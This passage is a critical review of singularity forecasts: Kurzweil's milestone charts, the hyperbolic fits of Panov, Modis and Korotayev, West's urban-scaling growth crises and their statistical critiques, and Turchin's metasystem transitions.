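DNA, for instance, guided the evolution of animals with brains, and human brains then produced technology. The scheme resembles the metasystem transitions of evolutionary theory, though Kurzweil defines his epochs by how they store information rather than by a new level of control. The Singularity begins with Epoch Five and spreads beyond the Earth in Epoch Six. It is therefore one step in a series, and Kurzweil calls it "the next high-level paradigm shift".

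He nevertheless treats the Singularity as unique. In every earlier period of technology, people had to think of the next invention, so the speed of human thought limited the speed of progress. Critics told him that progress must therefore stop accelerating when it becomes too fast for people to follow. He answers that machine intelligence will remove this limit, and that the Singularity allows the series to continue. It will look like a rupture in history to people who have not enhanced their own minds, but it may not to those who have merged with machines. He and the philosopher Max More also discussed how sharp the break would be.

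Kurzweil's dates have changed little in 25 years. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It predicted that people and computers would merge by 2099. The 2005 book kept the end of the 2020s for the Turing test and gave 2045 for the Singularity. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. It predicts that people will connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s and extend their minds many millions-fold by 2045. According to the Cato Institute's review, the new book places the start of the Fifth Epoch at the end of this decade. Since the Singularity is supposed to begin with that epoch, 2029 could be its first year and 2045 a date well into it. This fits his definition of the Singularity as a period, but makes it hard to say by what year his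 prediction could be judged wrong.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law of accelerating returns as a claim that the Singularity is inevitable. That claim depends on lists of milestones for evidence from before the age of computers.

### How to build a milestone series

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

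Kurzweil chose these events himself, and he anticipated the complaint that he had picked ones that fit the trend. He therefore made a second chart from fifteen lists by different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points formed a thicker band, but the trend was the same.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster in Switzerland, supplied the data for a third chart. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected thirteen sets of milestones, grouped identical or related events from different sets into clusters, and gave each cluster a date. The result was 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and started with the Milky Way.

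In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list without knowing of Modis's work. He found twenty "biospheric revolutions", his term for major crises or changes in the development of life and society. The table compares the later part of his list with Modis's. Modis's dates count back from 2000.

| Modis | Date | Panov | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 9000 BC | Neolithic revolution | 10,000–7000 BC |
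| Wheel, writing, first empires | 2900 BC | Urban revolution | 4000–3000 BC |
| Democracy, city states, Buddha | 440 BC | Iron Age empires, new religions and philosophies | 800–500 BC |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | AD 560 | Start of the Middle Ages | AD 400–630 |
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | Printing, first industrial revolution | 1450–1550 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | Steam and electricity | 1830–1840 |
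| Modern physics, cars, radio | 1900 | – | – |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | Information revolution | 1950 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | Collapse of the communist bloc, global information | 1991 |

The two lists agree less well on the distant past. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones, including the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, and Panov lists seven. The Australian economist Graeme Snooks had already compared the intervals between great changes in life and society in 1996. He also found that the intervals were shrinking, but he did not calculate when they would reach zero.

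Panov found that each phase was, on average, 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Suppose that one interval lasts 1,000 years. At this ratio, the next six last about 375, 140, 53, 20, 7 and 3 years. These seven intervals total about 1,597 years, and the sum never exceeds 1,599 however many more we add. Infinitely many further transitions would therefore have to fit into the remaining two years.

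The same reasoning works for the whole history of life. Panov's formula is

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where tₙ is the date of transition number n, T is the four billion years since life began, α is the ratio of 2.67, and t* is the date at which the transitions pile up. Each transition divides the time remaining by 2.67. After only 22 of them, four billion years have shrunk to less than two. Panov's best estimate of t* was 2004, the year after he first presented the calculation.

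### Korotayev's hyperbola

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev at first doubted both lists. He had many complaints about the choice of events and their dates, and began to take them seriously only after he had analysed them himself. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used a step that Panov had introduced. Dividing one year by the interval after each milestone gives a rate, the number of milestones per year. Korotayev then looked for the best curve of the form

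y = C/(t* − t)^β

Here y is the rate at time t, and t* is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. C sets how frequent milestones are overall, and β sets how steeply the rate rises. If β is 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola, and the rate doubles whenever the time left until t* halves.

| Series | C | β | Date (t*) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's list, as used by Kurzweil | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
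| Panov's list | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the formula explains, so both fits look nearly perfect. Because β is so close to 1, Korotayev drops it. For the Kurzweil series, this leaves y = 2.054/(2029 − t), or roughly two divided by the number of years remaining until 2029. The formula gives about one milestone per billion years when two billion years remain, one per thousand years in AD 29, when 2,000 remain, and one per century in 1829, when 200 remain. It also implies that y′ = y²/C, which is hyperbolic growth.

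Kurzweil called the pattern exponential. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025), a reprint of the analysis, shows that an exponential curve fits the same data very badly, with an R² of 0.28. This is because, if the rate of progress had always doubled every ten years, it would have been about a million times slower in 1800 than in 2000. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil printed a textbook hyperbola a few pages after his countdown chart without noticing that the two had the same shape.

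The R² makes the fit look better than it is. The fit is on a logarithmic scale, and the intervals range from six billion years to 45 years. Over such a wide range, a formula can be well off on individual intervals and still have an R² above 0.99. Checked against Modis's dates, Korotayev's formula typically misses an interval by about a fifth. The time between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens* is about 50% longer than the formula predicts.

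The date of 2029 also depends on very few points, those from the last few centuries, because moving the singularity by fifty years makes almost no difference to the fit for a milestone 100,000 years ago. Taken alone, the interval from 1900 to 1950 implies a singularity in 2003, and the interval from 1950 to 1995 implies one in 2042. Panov's method gave 2004 for a list from which Korotayev obtained 2027. Korotayev cautions against taking the close agreement between his dates too seriously, because much of it is coincidence.

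He does take the shape of the curve seriously, and he finds the same shape in world population. Von Foerster's curve for population had an exponent of 0.99, again very close to 1. Korotayev thinks the two patterns have a common cause. Using Alexey Fomin's calculations, he notes that the human population grew by a factor of roughly 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the intervals shrank by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8. If each revolution multiplies the population by α, and a larger population has proportionally more inventors, the next revolution should come α times sooner. The rate of revolutions then rises in proportion to population. This is Kremer's mechanism for economic growth, applied to milestones. It plausibly explains the human part of the series, but not the first 99.9% of Panov's four billion years, when there were no human inventors.

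The comparison with population also leads Korotayev to reject Kurzweil's conclusion. Population stopped following its hyperbola in the early 1970s, and Korotayev expects milestones to do the same. He reads the date of 2027 or 2029 as a sign of a turning point, after which change slows for a long time, and he thinks the slowing has already begun. He cites research that finds a slowdown in economic growth and innovation since about the early 1970s. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, had put the singularity of his own series at 1981 and treated the years since as a period of slowing.

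The lists themselves show no slowdown after 1973, since the milestones that fit the hyperbola so well include those of 1950 and 1995. Korotayev takes the slowdown from other data, which creates some tension in the argument. If those data are a better guide to recent decades than the lists, it is hard to see why we need the lists to understand the present.

Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one, and expect it to begin an era of technological singularity with a fundamental change in how humanity evolves. Korotayev had earlier interpreted the same dates as a turning point towards slower change. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a slower period might follow a fundamental change, but agreement on the date does not imply agreement on what will happen then.

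### Nazaretyan's fork

The psychologist and historian Akop Nazaretyan reads the date as a choice between several futures. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, argues that evolution on Earth cannot continue the pattern of the last four billion years, because the intervals would shrink to nothing. He therefore expects a transition comparable to the origin of life sometime this century, with three possible outcomes:

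- Civilisation collapses, and the Earth eventually becomes a lifeless body like the Moon.
- Development stops at about its present level of complexity, which postpones collapse but probably doesn't prevent it.
- Intelligence moves to a higher level and begins to influence events on a cosmic scale.

In Nazaretyan's view, earlier crises offered the same three paths, and life on Earth took the upward one each time. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because if life had taken another path even once, there might be nobody here to compile the list.

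He thinks the outcome depends on a "techno-humanitarian balance". The more powerful a society's tools and weapons are, the better it must be at restraining its members. He writes a society's internal stability as f₁(R)/f₂(T), where R is the quality of its cultural restraints and T is its technological power. More technology protects people against droughts and invaders, but it leaves them more exposed to their own bad decisions. As evidence that restraint has kept up so far, he cites a long-run fall in the share of people who die by violence. Between 2000 and 2010 there were about 500,000 violent deaths a year in a population of nearly seven billion, which he believed to be the lowest rate ever. He became more pessimistic after 2011, and came to think that the astronomer Martin Rees was too optimistic in giving civilisation even odds of surviving this century.

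R and T have no units, so the formula expresses the idea but doesn't test it. Nazaretyan's three outcomes, collapse, standstill and advance, cover nearly everything that could happen, so only his timing could turn out to be wrong. He says that Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil independently and unanimously placed the singularity around the middle of the century. Korotayev points out that this is a mistake, because Snooks calculated no date, Kurzweil did not derive his from the milestone curve, and Panov's was 2004.

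### History or memory

All these interpretations assume that the lists reflect something real, not just the bias towards recent events that Sandberg described. The lists give his objection some support. Modis treats the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles as a single milestone, although they span well over a hundred million years. Panov, working in Moscow in 2003, gave the collapse of the communist bloc the same rank as the extinction of the dinosaurs.

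A more exact version of the objection explains even the shape of the curve. The past can be divided into eight bands, each reaching ten times further back than the last, from 100 to 1,000 years ago up to one to ten billion years ago. Modis's list has three milestones in six of the bands, four in one and two in one. Panov's has two or three in every band. An author who knew nothing about acceleration but felt that each band deserved about three entries would produce a list whose intervals are a constant fraction of the time before the present, which is what a hyperbola requires. The exponent would be close to 1, and the singularity would fall near the date of writing.

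The Weber–Fechner law in psychology describes a similar effect. People judge differences in proportion to size, so ten years seems long in recent history but negligible in the Bronze Age. Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that this could produce a hyperbolic series but concludes that real acceleration is the main explanation for the lists of Modis and Panov.

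His strongest evidence is that the two authors worked independently. Panov used thirty sources, mostly Russian, and Modis used none of them. Only the origin of life has the same name and date on both lists, yet the two formulas are almost identical. This is good evidence against the charge that one author copied the other or picked events to fit a particular curve, but weaker evidence against the charge that they shared a way of thinking, because authors who spread their milestones evenly over the bands get nearly the same formula whichever events they choose.

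Kurzweil's fifteen lists have a similar weakness. Combining lists removes the peculiarities of each author but leaves any bias they all share. The lists are also not fully independent, since two of the fifteen are by Modis, who built his canonical list by merging other people's. Encyclopaedias and museums also draw on much the same textbooks.

One way to test this is to look at the dates people calculated from such lists in the past. If the singularity is an effect of memory, the calculated date should move forward as time passes and always lie just ahead. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated a date of 1921, which fits this explanation, as does Panov's date of 2004. But a second version of Adams's calculation gave 2025, and Grinchenko's date was already twenty years in the past when he published it. The record is too short and too mixed to settle the question.

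Some of the acceleration is certainly real. For its first two billion years or so, life consisted of simple cells without nuclei, and new fossils are unlikely to change that picture much. Nor would better records of the Stone Age show it changing as fast as the twentieth century. It is much less certain that the acceleration follows one exact formula from the first cells to the Internet. Whether a list of milestones shows acceleration throughout also depends on where it starts. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic evolution slowed down for a few billion years after the Big Bang, before the acceleration on Earth. Kurzweil's list starts with the Milky Way, which leaves out most of that period.

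In principle, the formula could also be tested on events since the list ended. After the Internet in 1995, Korotayev's equation for the Kurzweil series predicts further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. An enthusiast could probably find an advance in AI for each of these dates, but Modis, who made the list, counts only one.

### Modis and the end of acceleration

Modis never accepted Kurzweil's reading of his data. He assumes that every milestone on the list is equally important, and that importance is the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is therefore

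ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is a constant and ΔT is the interval to the next milestone. As *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out, the resulting curve can be either the first half of an S-curve or a run towards a singularity. The data alone cannot easily distinguish them. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve and kept the logistic one, partly because it fitted well and partly on grounds of common sense. His 2002 article concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would. Korotayev dates this peak to about 2000.

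Assuming that all milestones are equally important gives strange results. On Modis's latest list, 4,620 years pass between agriculture and writing, and 28 years between the Internet and AI, so by his formula the Internet added 165 times as much complexity as agriculture and the first cities. He defends the assumption as a simplification, arguing that each event was important enough to reshape what followed. But it means that a short interval counts as a large gain in complexity by definition.

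Modis made an unusually clear forecast in 2002 and later checked it. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* reports that the exponential curve had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The logistic curve put the next milestone around 2033, and Modis thought it might be a group of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Twenty years after the original article, the forecast of slowing looked good.

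Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dates it to 2023 in his latest list. The wait after 1995 was thus 28 years, whereas the exponential curve had predicted 13 and the logistic curve 38. The logistic forecast was closer, but its error counts against his argument because change came faster than he expected.

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) presents a new curve based on 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. The curve peaks between the Internet and AI, a couple of decades later than the 2002 estimate. The next milestone is expected around 2050, probably from bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. If the curve is right, another milestone will follow about 35 years later, and the one after that about 57 years later still.

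Modis supports the idea of a peak with an analogy from physics. A cup of coffee with cream is simple to describe when the cream sits on top and again when it has fully mixed in, and most complex in between, while the cream swirls. He also notes that, by his fit, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, and suggests that a generation born then would make its greatest contribution to complexity some 25 years later. He does not claim that this proves a causal link. The coffee analogy shows that complexity can rise and fall, but it is not evidence that human society is now near the middle of the process.

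By Modis's own dates, the last four intervals are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The most recent is the shortest on the list, although the two equal intervals in the twentieth century had looked like the start of a levelling off. So as of late 2026, the predicted slowdown has not appeared in his series. It exists only in his forecast that the next milestone will come 27 years after AI and that later intervals will be longer. Three of those 27 years have passed. An equally important milestone in the early 2030s would be strong evidence against his forecast, if he or someone else agreed to add it to the list. The compilers have also been flexible about older entries. Modis's earlier list put *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago and fire 325,000 years ago. The 2026 version puts fire first, at 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000.

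## Growth crises postponed by faster innovation

Korotayev and Modis expect the long acceleration to fade into slower change, whereas the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues expect it to end in a crisis unless a major innovation comes first. Such an innovation restarts growth, but the faster growth then leads to another crisis, usually after a shorter time. The idea comes from a study of cities that West co-authored, *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007). In its model, a growing city approaches one finite-time singularity after another and has to escape each one.

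### What changes when a city doubles

Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes within the same country or region. They treated a city as a single labour market, made up of a core and the places from which many people commute to it. For each quantity Y, such as total wages, they fitted a power law:

Y = Y₀N^β

Here N is the city's population and Y₀ sets the general level of Y. The exponent β determines how Y changes with population. If β is 1, a city with twice the population has twice as much Y. The last column of the table shows, for each exponent, how much Y per person changes when population doubles.

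| Quantity | Place and year | Cities | β (95% range) | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 331 | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | +21% |
| GDP | EU, 1999–2003 | 196 | 1.26 (1.09–1.46) | +20% |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 287 | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | +12% |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 361 | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | +9% |
| Housing | US, 1990 | 316 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | 0 |
| Length of electrical cables | Germany, 2002 | 380 | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | −9% |
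| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 29 | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | −11% |
| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 318 | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | −15% |

Things each household needs for itself, such as a home, have exponents near 1. Infrastructure has exponents around 0.8, because people in a large city share it more efficiently. Wages, patents and crime depend on interactions between people and have exponents between about 1.1 and 1.3. A later theory of social networks in cities gives an exponent of about 7/6 for this group.

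The pace of life rises with city size, and the researchers found that people walk slightly faster in larger cities. Animals show the opposite pattern. An elephant uses less energy per kilogram than a mouse, and its heart beats more slowly.

### The growth equation

A city spends its output on keeping its existing people and adding new ones. If it costs R a year to maintain one person and E to add one, then Y = RN + E(dN/dt), where dN/dt is the number of people added per year. Replacing Y with the power law and rearranging gives

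dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

The first term is the growth the city could afford if upkeep were free, and the second is what upkeep takes away. Suppose each person produces 140 units a year and needs 100, and a new person costs 2,000. The surplus of 40 then pays for growth of 2% a year. What happens next depends on β:

- **Below 1:** Output per person falls as the city grows, and so does the surplus. With β at 0.85, growth stops when the city is about nine times its original size. The population follows an S-curve.
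- **Equal to 1:** Output per person stays at 140, so the city grows by 2% a year indefinitely. This is exponential growth.
- **Above 1:** Output per person rises with size. With β at 1.15, the growth rate is 2.8% by the time the city has doubled, and it keeps rising. The population reaches infinity at a finite date.

No city can reach that date, because resources run out first. If shortages push output per person below 100, the city starts to shrink. A smaller city produces less per person when β is above 1, so the decline reinforces itself and ends in collapse. However, the equation has no term for resources. It shows that growth cannot continue on the same curve. The shortage and the collapse depend on a separate argument about what happens before the singularity.

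### Why innovations must come faster

The effect of size is easiest to see without upkeep. The equation then becomes dN/dt = aN^b, where a combines the costs and the level of output, and b is the exponent. For b above 1, a city of size N₀ reaches infinity after

t = N₀^(1−b)/(a(b−1))

With b at 1.15 and a held constant, starting ten times larger multiplies this time by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, so the larger city has about 29% less time. Upkeep increases the difference. In the example with 140 units of output, a city ten times larger would have 44% less time.

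Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that a city of a million people has very roughly 50 years before a growth crisis. With b = 1.15, if each innovation came after another tenfold increase in population, the next three time limits would be about 35, 25 and 18 years. Infinitely many such cycles would fit into 171 years, so the series of innovations would itself reach a singularity.

Shrinking intervals have a finite sum only if they shrink fast enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this requirement the "Zeno condition". If each cycle added a million people instead of multiplying the population by ten, the limits would be 50, 45, 42, 41 years and so on. Innovations would still have to come faster and faster, but the sum of the limits would grow without bound, so there would be no final date.

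West and his co-authors describe this as an accelerating treadmill. Several major innovations already arrive within a single human lifetime, and people have to adapt to each one. According to Ramapo College's review of West's book *Scale*, he doubts that they can keep adapting. His argument does not require intelligent machines, which is one reason the physicist Sean Carroll, on Preposterous Universe, finds it more believable than other accounts of a singularity. West has not softened his view. Peter Hinssen's interview with him, *The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies* (2026), is about why civilisation may be near its breaking point.

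The argument from larger cities to faster innovation is incomplete, though. The time left before breakdown depends only on the city's present size and on a. A city that grows from one million to ten million on its original curve then has 35 years left. If an innovation starts a "new" cycle at ten million with the same a, the city still has 35 years left, so the innovation has postponed nothing. An innovation gains time only if it lowers a, which slows growth at first. One that simply made everyone more productive would raise a and bring the breakdown closer.

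Whether innovations have to come faster and faster therefore depends on how much each one lowers a. If a fell by 29% with every tenfold increase in population, all the cycles would be equally long. Bettencourt and colleagues link the length of a cycle to the time a person needs to become productive, about 20 years, which gives some reason to expect a fairly stable value. But they do not work out how an innovation changes the other costs in the equation, and the acceleration depends on those changes.

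Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the model to whole civilisations. They suggest we may see no sign of extraterrestrials because civilisations either burn out or give up endless growth to survive. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, connect the model with AI. They think an AI singularity and an urban one could arrive in the same period because technology both drives economic growth and depends on it, but they call this "plausible—though not established".

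### A critical date that innovation cannot move

Johansen and Sornette found much the same acceleration in economic data as in world population. They used De Long's estimates of world output and six stock indices, including a reconstruction of the Dow Jones back to 1790. All of them had grown faster than exponentially.

The date of the singularity was much harder to find, because many different curves fitted almost equally well. The researchers so chose possible dates in advance and checked how well each one fitted the data. Dates from 2030 to 2060 all fitted reasonably well. When they let the date vary, a simple curve gave 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index. They then added oscillations that become quicker as the singularity approaches, as happens in some materials before they break. This moved the date for the Dow to 2053, close to their estimate of 2052 for population and to Roodman's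 later median of 2047.

The agreement between population and the Dow is weaker evidence than it looks. Johansen and Sornette rejected most of their fits to the Dow, partly because the oscillations did not resemble those they had found before earlier stock market crashes. The five fits they kept had to have oscillations within a range that also included the population result. The population date also changed noticeably when they left out the figures after 1970, so it depends partly on the decades in which population growth was already slowing.

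They attribute this to population, capital and technology reinforcing one another. In one of their models, the population is constant and new knowledge depends on existing knowledge and on capital. A singularity occurs if the exponents of these two inputs add up to more than 1, even if neither input could cause one alone. This is because knowledge raises output, which pays for the capital that helps produce more knowledge.

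Sandberg classes both Johansen and Sornette's account and West's as complexity disasters, but they differ about what innovation can do. In West's account, a major innovation postpones the crisis. Johansen and Sornette think that innovation of the familiar kind cannot prevent the change of regime, because such innovation is part of the feedback that causes the change. They suggest three possible outcomes: a long decline as the environment deteriorates, an economy based on knowledge instead of material wealth, or the settlement of other planets. Settling other planets could start a new period of acceleration and end in another singularity, probably centuries later. Their account can therefore be sequential too, but with far fewer breaks than West's.

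Their curve projected that the Dow would reach 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, although they advised readers to take such extrapolations with a "hand-full of salt". The index first closed above 40,000 in 2024 and was still far below 100,000 in 2026. This counts against the curve that gave the 2053 date, but it does not disprove a change of regime around 2050.

### Is it really a power law?

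West's model requires output per person to rise with city size. The statistician Cosma Shalizi tested this on 366 American metropolitan areas. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011), he first reproduced the earlier result that total output rose with population with an exponent of 1.12, and population explained 96% of the variation. When he repeated the analysis with output per person, population explained only 24% of the variation.

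The two analyses use the same data and the same power law. The first analysis looks impressive because total output is population multiplied by output per person, and New York produces more than a small town mainly because it has more people. Shalizi calculated that population would explain 94% of the variation in total output even if output per person had nothing to do with city size.

He then tried other curves for output per person. They predicted it about equally well, but they have very different consequences in the growth equation.

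| Output per person | Typical error | Long-run growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 26.1% | Infinite at a finite date |
| Logarithm of population | 26.3% | Ever faster, but always finite |
| S-curve that levels off | 25.7% | Eventually exponential |
| The same in every city | 30% | Exponential |

The data therefore cannot tell us whether there is a singularity at all. Shalizi called the extrapolation to one "speculative at best".

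Shalizi also suggested that large cities have higher output because specialists such as surgeons need many customers and so gather in a few central places. When he controlled for the shares of four industries (information technology, finance, professional services and company management), the effect of population disappeared. This part of his argument is less decisive, because size may make a city richer by attracting such industries. Shalizi considers this implausible, since it would mean that adding people to a city automatically changes its mix of industries.

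Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, replied that the logarithmic curve makes absurd predictions for small places. Fitted to American patents, it predicts none in towns of fewer than about 200 people. Fitted to murders in Brazil, it predicts none in places of fewer than 14,454 people, although such places plainly have murders. They added that a logarithmic curve would still make growth accelerate, and would be hard to distinguish from a power law until very close to the singularity.

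This is a good argument against the logarithm, but evidence from small towns cannot establish what happens in the largest cities. If output per person levels off there, growth falls back to exponential and the series of crises disappears. Even according to the reply, real cities grow in a more complex way than the equation describes, and changes in Y₀ over time "cannot be ignored". Since Y₀ is part of *a*, the length of later cycles remains uncertain.

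### Where a city ends

The exponents also depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, built more than 20,000 alternative maps of the cities of England and Wales. They joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, then added places that sent more than a chosen share of their commuters to the city. Most measures, including total income, were roughly proportional to a city's population whichever map the researchers used.

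Patents did not, but their exponent was unstable. It was above 1 when the analysis included every city with more than 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000, the researchers could no longer rule out an exponent of exactly 1. Some cities of over 100,000 people had no patents in a decade, while Cambridge had far more than its size would suggest.

Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn had argued that such results can come from splitting one city into several or merging several into one, which tends to push the exponent towards 1 and hide the benefits of size. This could explain the results for some of the 20,000 maps, but probably not all, because the maps include plausible metropolitan areas based on commuting. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that London may be a special case, so closely tied to the rest of the country that no boundary separates them properly. Hyejin Youn co-wrote both papers.

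For some quantities, using a different city boundary moves the exponent from above 1 to below 1, which *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) calls a serious problem. In West's model, growth would then follow an S-curve instead of reaching a singularity. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (Leitão, Miotto and colleagues, 2016) applied five statistical models to 15 datasets and found that the evidence for an exponent other than 1 also depended heavily on how each model treated random variation between cities.

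### Many cities at once, or one city over time

Even a perfectly measured exponent might not describe how a single city changes as it grows. Bettencourt and colleagues compared many cities in the same year, then used the result to predict the growth of individual cities. This prediction works only if a town of 100,000 that grows to a million comes to resemble today's cities of a million.

Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, tested this with wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. Comparing cities with each other gave an exponent of about 1.13 in 2006, which hardly changed over the years. Following each city separately over time gave an average exponent between 4 and 5, with large differences between cities.

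These high figures do not mean that the singularity is closer. If a city's population grows by 1% a year and its wages by 5%, its exponent is 5, even if wages are rising at that rate across the whole country. The result shows that individual cities do not follow the curve found by comparing cities with one another. Built-up area is a clearer example. Across 19 cities, area rose with population with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7, which suggests that a city becomes denser as it grows. Yet each city's own area had grown roughly in proportion to its population, at least for long periods.

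This is a bigger problem for West's crises than for urban scaling in general. Large cities may well be more productive because of their size, but the growth equation depends on how much more a particular city will produce when it gets larger. National growth, local history and new technology make that effect very hard to isolate. *Measuring growth and convergence at the mesoscale* (2026) also finds that urban growth follows no fixed law over time. Among the richest urban areas, growth in output per person has slowed markedly. This is only indirect evidence against an accelerating treadmill, because rich cities are not always large.

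### Looking for a reset

The 2007 paper's main historical evidence for resets is the population of New York City. The city's growth rate shows several periods of acceleration, each shorter than the one before, with brief slowdowns between them. The slowdowns fit the requirement that an innovation first lower *a*. The lengths of the periods match the formula with an exponent of 1.09, at which a tenfold larger population would shorten the time by only 19%.

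However, the paper identifies the resets from the growth rate itself and does not name the innovations that caused them, so an ordinary pause in growth would look the same as a reset. Migration is another possible cause. *The growth equation of cities* (2020) argues that rare, very large movements of people between cities shape their populations, and New York grew through several waves of immigration. Growth could speed up when a wave arrived and slow down when it ended, without any innovation or approaching collapse.

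Bettencourt and colleagues cite world population and waves of technological change as wider support. They take the waves from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, so that evidence has the same weaknesses as his milestone lists. World population growth accelerated for centuries, but a single hyperbolic curve describes that acceleration without resets.

A list of crises is closer to what the model requires. Johansen and Sornette mention work by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou, who analysed the dates of 14 economic crises in Western history, from 6500 BC to 1975. The time remaining until a critical date of about 2080 shrinks by a factor of 1.32 from each crisis to the next. By that rule, the next two crises should have come in about 2000 and 2020. There were recessions near both dates, but the rule does not predict the financial crisis of 2008. It also does not show whether an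 innovation ended each crisis.

A fair test would begin with a list of innovations dated without looking at growth figures. Researchers could then check, in many cities, whether growth slowed and picked up again after each innovation, and whether larger cities had shorter cycles. Marquis and Barthelemy tested the exponent, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the mechanism, but neither paper dates a reset.

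The model also predicts that, within a cycle, larger cities should grow by a higher percentage each year than smaller ones with the same costs. Urban economists usually assume instead that a city's percentage growth does not depend on its size, which is known as Gibrat's law.

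## Earlier transitions in evolution and possible later ones

West's resets are hard to identify because only a change in growth marks them. Other writers define a transition by the new kind of organisation or mind that appears, and treat any faster growth afterwards as a consequence. These accounts place the coming Singularity in a series that may include the origin of life, the first animals able to learn, and further steps beyond human intelligence.

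### A new level of control

The cybernetician and Soviet dissident Valentin Turchin gave this idea its most exact form, the metasystem transition, in which many copies of a system join into a larger whole and the whole acquires a new part that controls them. He explains it in *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, a chapter of his 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science*.

The usual example is the many-celled animal, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, by Turchin and Cliff Joslyn, describes in stages. Copies of a cell that can live on its own begin to stay together, and at first the only control is whatever holds them in place. Because each cell no longer has to do everything, some specialise as muscle or nerve cells and lose abilities they would need to live alone. Cells then form tissues and tissues form organs, which hormones and nerves coordinate. The hydra, a small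 water animal with two layers of cells, shows an early result. When it is pricked with a needle, nerve cells pass the irritation to muscle fibres and the whole body squeezes into a tiny ball, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Irritability*.

Turchin thinks a control system begins to form while there are still few copies of the cell, rather than after the cells have multiplied, as one might expect. Control makes further copies useful, so their number then grows rapidly. If he is right, a burst of growth is a sign that a transition has already begun.

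Turchin also defines transitions by activity. In each one, a new activity starts to control what was previously the highest one.

| Controlled activity | New activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | A cell swims with flagella |
| Movement | Simple reflex | A hydra contracts when pricked |
| Simple reflex | Complex reflex | An ant follows elaborate inborn programmes |
| Complex reflex | Associating | A dog learns that a whistle means food |
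| Associating | Human thinking | A person connects things never experienced together |
| Human thinking | Culture | A society shapes how its members think |

The two definitions do not always agree. Turchin says that the joining of cells into a body is a purely structural change that his formulas cannot describe, because single cells can already react to their surroundings. The usual example of a metasystem transition is therefore missing from his main series.

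The concept is also very broad. Turchin and Joslyn allow a transition with only one controlled system and no copying. They even count the programming language Fortran, which few people would call a singularity, because its translator program controls the production of the programs that run the machine. Sandberg describes the model as largely qualitative and points out that a transition remains undefined until someone models how the subsystems behave.

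### A global superorganism

In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), the cybernetician Francis Heylighen applies the idea to humanity as a whole. He treats a system as living if it produces its own parts, as a cell does. People and their tools produce more people and tools, so a society can qualify. World society does, but a single country does not because it imports people, goods and knowledge.

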